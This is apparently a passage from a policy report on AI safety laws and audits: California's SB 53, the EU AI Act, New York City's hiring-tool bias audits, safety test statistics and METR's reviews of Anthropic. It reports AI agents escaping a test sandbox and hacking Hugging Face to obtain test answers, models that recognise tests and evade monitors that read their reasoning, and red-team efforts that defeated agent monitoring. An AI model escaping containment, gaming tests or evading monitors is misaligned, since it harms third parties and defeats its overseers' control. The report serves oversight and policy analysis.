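In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. The models ran as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without further instructions, inside a test environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently because they had inferred that it held the answers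 to the test.

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and said it had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests.

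The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims.

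### What compliance changed

SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents escaped. One attack cannot show whether there would have been more without the law, but it shows a gap in what the law covers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state in August to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass other companies' security, and to strengthen protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls. These requests suggest that a developer could comply with the existing law without taking the precautions that mattered most in July.

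OpenAI already knew of some of those precautions. After the attack, it admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and faster intervention. Residual risk may well fall if OpenAI keeps these promises, but it made them because of the attack and the publicity, not because of a compliance check.

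The attack did not trigger a report under SB 53. A senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Its definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to subvert its safety controls. Lawyers could argue over whether the escape was deception of that kind, but the state evidently did not think so. Illinois's law, which the governor had signed only days earlier, has a similar definition and would probably not have required a report either.

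SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had a wider definition that included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of severe harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the bill. It might have brought the attack to the state's attention sooner, but it would not necessarily have stopped the attack, because OpenAI could not report an escape it had not noticed.

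The European rules did more to inform the regulator. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before disclosing these publicly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

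The Act may not cover testing, because it regulates models on the European market and developers often test a model before they release it. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to models in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but take effect once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Act does not require a developer to contain a dangerous test until containment has failed. A court may eventually have to decide whether the official is right.

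### Enforcement in Europe

Until August 2026, the AI Office depended on developers' goodwill. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with advanced hacking skills in spring 2026, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set of requests, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine, and if the answers are not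 enough, the office can evaluate a model itself.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told reporters that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Developers cannot report incidents they have failed to notice. A stricter deadline or a larger fine would help with those only by giving developers a reason to look harder.

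Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. After four months of questions, it is too early to judge whether the office will make developers safer, but its legal powers have already brought in information it could not previously demand.

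### Enforcement in California

The main public claims that a developer has broken SB 53 come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for extra safeguards at that rating against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

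The dispute illustrates how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company wrote itself. OpenAI complied if its own reading is right, and broke the law if the Midas Project's is. Even in the second case, OpenAI could avoid a repeat by rewriting the sentence. It would have to publish a justification, which might embarrass it, but it would not need the state's permission.

A second accusation, in September, concerned missing assessments. In May OpenAI had published a new framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. It assessed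 them under an older internal framework that has no category for loss of control, the danger that materialised in July.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. It has not explained why it published no tiers. This accusation is easier to check than the one in February because anyone can look for the tiers in the model reports. But even if OpenAI broke its promise, publishing a tier for loss of control would not by itself have sealed the test environment.

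No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state asked for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of improper profits and a court order to stop the alleged practices. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified.

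The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its published commitments or failing to report, not for the damage its models do. The state can use the older laws against misleading statements and danger to the public, and to obtain information. The attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, and the complaint attributes its figure of more than 80 losses of control to the company's admissions to his office. That figure was higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly, but California accuses the company of withholding most of the detail the state requested.

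State attorneys general and campaign groups have also turned to laws that are not specific to AI. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI in an August letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (City & State PA, 2026). SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing but gives the public no right to sue over other violations. Four campaign groups therefore sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If courts accept these claims, published frameworks may matter more than SB 53's small penalties suggest, because a plaintiff could use a broken promise as evidence that a developer misled the public.

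### Risks passed on to other firms

The frontier laws regulate developers, and most businesses that use AI are customers of those developers. A bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency may all build services on the same model. If the model has a flaw, all three are exposed to it, just as customers of one cloud provider are all exposed to its outages.

A framework may not address such a flaw even when the total cost is large. Suppose 20,000 firms build on one model, and a flaw lets criminals steal $40,000 from each. The total loss is $800m, which is below California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the developer has no duty under SB 53 to plan for it. CalMatters (2025) reports broader complaints that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

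Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could use their assessment of the frameworks to understand the risks they might inherit from a developer. But a customer that reads "as appropriate" in a framework learns little about what the developer will do, and it usually cannot inspect the model. In Europe, a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model will have to manage the tool's risks itself under Article 9. The model's developer must give it technical documentation, but documentation alone does not enable the company to fix the model.

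Contracts could fill part of the gap. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* advises companies to ask AI suppliers for terms on dangerous testing, containment, the ability to shut a system down and compensation. A large bank might obtain them, but a small firm will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Contracts also do not protect bystanders. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face because of what the agents inferred it stored, not because of anything it had bought. The economist Alex Tabarrok called this "a classic externality". The harm could have spread further, since Hugging Face hosts more than a million models and datasets that other developers use. Hugging Face was still checking whether customers' data was affected when it announced the intrusion.

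The thresholds leave another gap. Under California's SB 53, a developer with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue below $500m must report incidents and publish basic information, but does not need a framework. A developer whose models are all below 10^26 operations has no duties under the law and need not report even a serious incident, as LexBlog notes.

This exemption spares small companies the cost of compliance, and it is reasonable as long as only the largest training runs produce dangerous abilities. But training methods improve, and if the computing needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2029. It would be well under the American threshold and only just above the European one, but no less dangerous. A small developer may also have fewer security staff than OpenAI. California's Department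 of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but the legislature would have to enact them.

### The case for collecting evidence first

Supporters of SB 53 reply that it was never meant to settle how safe AI must be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after the veto of SB 1047, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and 12 co-authors including Ziosi, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but that waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. A law can ease this dilemma, on this view, by making developers disclose what measures they take and how well these work, and by giving officials the means to check. Legislators can then draw on this information to write stricter rules.

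Other industries offer some support for this. NHTSA could determine which car safety devices worked because it had a record of every fatal crash, while FedRAMP spent years examining documents that revealed little about actual security. A strict rule based on poor evidence might have required developers to keep using tests that models soon learned to pass. The authors' closeness to the subject has advantages and drawbacks, as one now works at Anthropic and another at the office that receives California's reports.

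SB 53 has had mixed results by its own standard. It has produced public commitments that outsiders can compare with a developer's conduct, and the Midas Project could not have made its accusations without them. But the public learned little from it about the most important incident of its first year. The facts came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, outside investigators and a subpoena under other laws. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

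Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public-records requests, which limits what anyone else can learn from them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature and the governor each year, but it must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how agents escaped could help others repeat it. Publishing a count of incidents by type and severity would carry much less risk, but under the present definition of an incident, the count for a year like 2026 could be close to zero.

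A wider definition would also let regulators measure whether the laws reduce risk. Catastrophes are too rare to show a trend, and there are too few frontier developers to compare regulated firms with unregulated ones. Losses of control during testing are common enough to track. Regulators could ask every developer how many agent runs it carried out, how many escaped their limits and how long each escape went unnoticed. If one developer had 80 escapes in a million runs one year and 40 in two million the next, its rate would have fallen by three-quarters. That fall would be credible only if someone outside the company had checked that its monitoring had not got worse.

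## Required audits and tests of AI systems

Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. New York City has required a narrower kind of audit since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144 on automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. Employers must also notify candidates that they use the tool.

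### What a bias audit calculates

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate, the share of applicants it selects, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

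US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, though the median may be far from the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's, which is the ratio in the audit, is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 60 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.67.

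A ratio can also fall below 0.8 by chance. If a tool selects 20% of applicants regardless of race, it will select ten from a group of 50 on average, but there is about a 19% chance that it will select seven or fewer, which would give a ratio of 0.7 or less. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but the results left out are mostly those for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

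### Why a missing audit may be lawful

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had published an audit. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other employers, such as shops and restaurants.

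The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer is covered if it gives a software score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and applicants cannot check that judgement.

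Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law. An employer without a public audit might not use these tools, or might have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it.

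That is a change in behaviour, but its effect on discrimination is unknown. People have to do the screening instead. Nobody has to audit them, and they may be more or less biased than the software. If they are more biased, the extra discrimination is part of D in the residual risk formula.

Some employers may be hiding bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but publishing a low ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case for much more money. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

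### Enforcement by complaint

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a software vendor, reports that DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The article also reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years, and that staff correctly directed three of the 12 test calls investigators made to the city's complaint line.

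Two complaints are poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants can complain only if they know that a tool screened them, and they usually depend on the employer to tell them. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble finding violations where employers disclosed nothing. DCWP has agreed to most of the recommendations, including more checks on its own initiative. A 2026 city law also orders a study of how these tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026*, 2026).

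### What the published audits reveal about discrimination

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among the 386 in 13 audit reports. The two findings are more compatible than they look, because each report contains many ratios. If nine low ratios were scattered at random across 13 reports, about half the reports would contain at least one.

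Neither finding shows how biased hiring tools are in general, since employers with bad results have a reason not to publish. The figures are also uncertain because many applicants do not give their sex or race, and the audits exclude them. Suppose the earlier example had another 50 applicants who did not give their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 50, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio of that rate to the men's rate would be 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2.

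Gerchick and colleagues calculated what share of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. The share was 70% in the worst case, and 28% under the more realistic assumption that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

Some audits did not measure the employer's hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data from the company that publishes it. Auditors may also use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores normally differ little between large groups, however biased the tool is.

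The law was partly meant to let job seekers avoid biased tools. But students who failed to find an audit clicked through 19 pages on average before giving up, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision.

A bias audit is more informative than a list of policies because it reports impact ratios, which measure outcomes. But these ratios do not show what would have happened without the law. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024, and some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. When another city passes such a law, researchers could measure its effect by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. They could do this before and after the law takes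 effect, both in that city and in a similar city without such a law. This difference-in-differences comparison would not depend on what employers chose to publish.

### What a clean safety test proves

Safety evaluations of frontier models often test for much rarer events than a rejected job application. Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 independent requests for help with a weapon. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 failures in ten million similar requests.

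For any large number of trials n without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The real number of failures may be far lower, or zero. But testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model would fail no more than once in ten million uses.

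Tests are rarely as independent as this calculation requires. If the 1,000 requests are 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the testers have effectively run only 50 trials, and the upper limit is 5.8%.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test, but people who want to misuse a model will look for requests the testers did not try. They can also try many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 78%. They may also approach a forbidden subject gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well may give a harmful answer by the fifth. Anthropic added that changing a question's format, for instance from multiple choice to open-ended, can alter the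 result.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can also underestimate what a model can do. If a model fails to complete a hacking task, the result shows only that the testers could not get it to succeed. The model may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough time.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a technical document published with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs that the model detected when it was being tested.

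These signs do not prove that a model behaves differently in tests than in actual use. If it does, a legal limit on the measured failure rate can provide little protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law allows the release of models that fail no more than 0.1% of tests. One model recognises 90% of tests and passes all of those, but fails 1% of the others. It therefore fails 0.1% of all tests and can be released. In actual use it also fails 1% of the time, ten times the limit, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

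Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise the emissions test, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A legal threshold could make this more likely. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may end up with a safer model or one that is better at spotting tests, and they can't tell which from the score alone.

Testers can compare how a model behaves in evaluations it seems to recognise as tests with how it behaves in the others. This works best when the model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, which it may not do. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Measuring failures in real use would give more reliable evidence, as Europe's road tests did for diesel cars, but those failures would affect real people.

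A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. The damage from these tests is another example of D, although the tests may also have revealed abilities that would have been more dangerous if undiscovered. According to Ryan, Anthropic has since paused many of its tests that give models internet access.

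### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some outside reviewers examine a developer's whole argument that its models are safe instead of relying on one test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the rating was "very low" in February.

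In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

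In the residual risk formula, this means residual risk was low mainly because the inherent loss (L) was low. If a later model could do ten times as much damage and the safeguards were no better, residual risk would be ten times as high. The finding of low risk also depends on the capability tests being right. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, but its report lists this possibility as a limitation, as well as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

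Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Even so, a right of veto makes published reviews harder to interpret because readers never learn about the ones a company blocks, just as New York's missing bias audits make the published audits harder to interpret.

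METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra access mattered. According to a METR statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so the public could not see all the evidence.

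Outside scrutiny has also exposed specific faults. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for incidents like those described above and found three. It found the fourth while gathering more records to share with METR.

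### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full report of each yearly audit, and the public will get a redacted summary, according to National Law Review. The state will therefore know if a report is missing, which avoids one problem with Local Law 144. The Illinois law also defines its scope by computing power and revenue, which are easier to check than how much weight an employer gives to a score.

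The auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. If the developer promised in its framework to test for hacking ability, the auditor can confirm that it ran the test. The auditor does not have to judge whether the test could have detected the ability or whether the safeguards are strong enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get an excellent report every year. The audit would give it another reason to avoid precise promises.

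Checking compliance can still reduce risk where practice differs from policy. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons were switched off for 133 million chats with contractors. The gap lasted about eleven months, until April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. The safeguard would have appeared to be in place to an auditor who read only the policy, but one with access to the company's systems might have found the gap much sooner by checking which traffic passed through the filters.

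The value of the audits will therefore depend largely on access. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses New York's rules as an example of a law that leaves auditors to settle how they get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors there often cannot examine the software, because the employer hires them but a vendor owns the tool. Frontier developers own their models and can open their records to auditors, either by choice or because the state requires it.

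Anthropic has agreed to give METR researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. Wider access also makes the auditor a target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, but believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

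In National Law Review's account of the law, no public body assigns or pays the auditors. If developers hire their own, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had. One firm in New York may already have been lenient. It graded hiring tools against its own standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool, even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, though employers may have kept failed audits private.

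Illinois could adopt parts of the Gujarat reform by charging developers a fee and paying the auditors itself. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because few firms have the necessary expertise and some may already work for the developers.

The state could also test the auditors by asking a developer to plant known faults in a copy of its systems and checking which ones the auditors find. The faults could include a disabled filter or a model trained to misbehave in certain situations. Rahaman and colleagues tested payment-card scanners in a similar way. If an auditor missed most of the planted faults, its report that a developer's systems had no faults would give little reassurance.

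A yearly audit may also arrive too late to affect the models it covers. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If developers keep that pace, an annual report will mostly describe models that newer ones have replaced. Auditors could still check controls that carry over from one model to the next, such as monitoring and the isolation of test environments, but developers would need to tell them about any changes made during the year.
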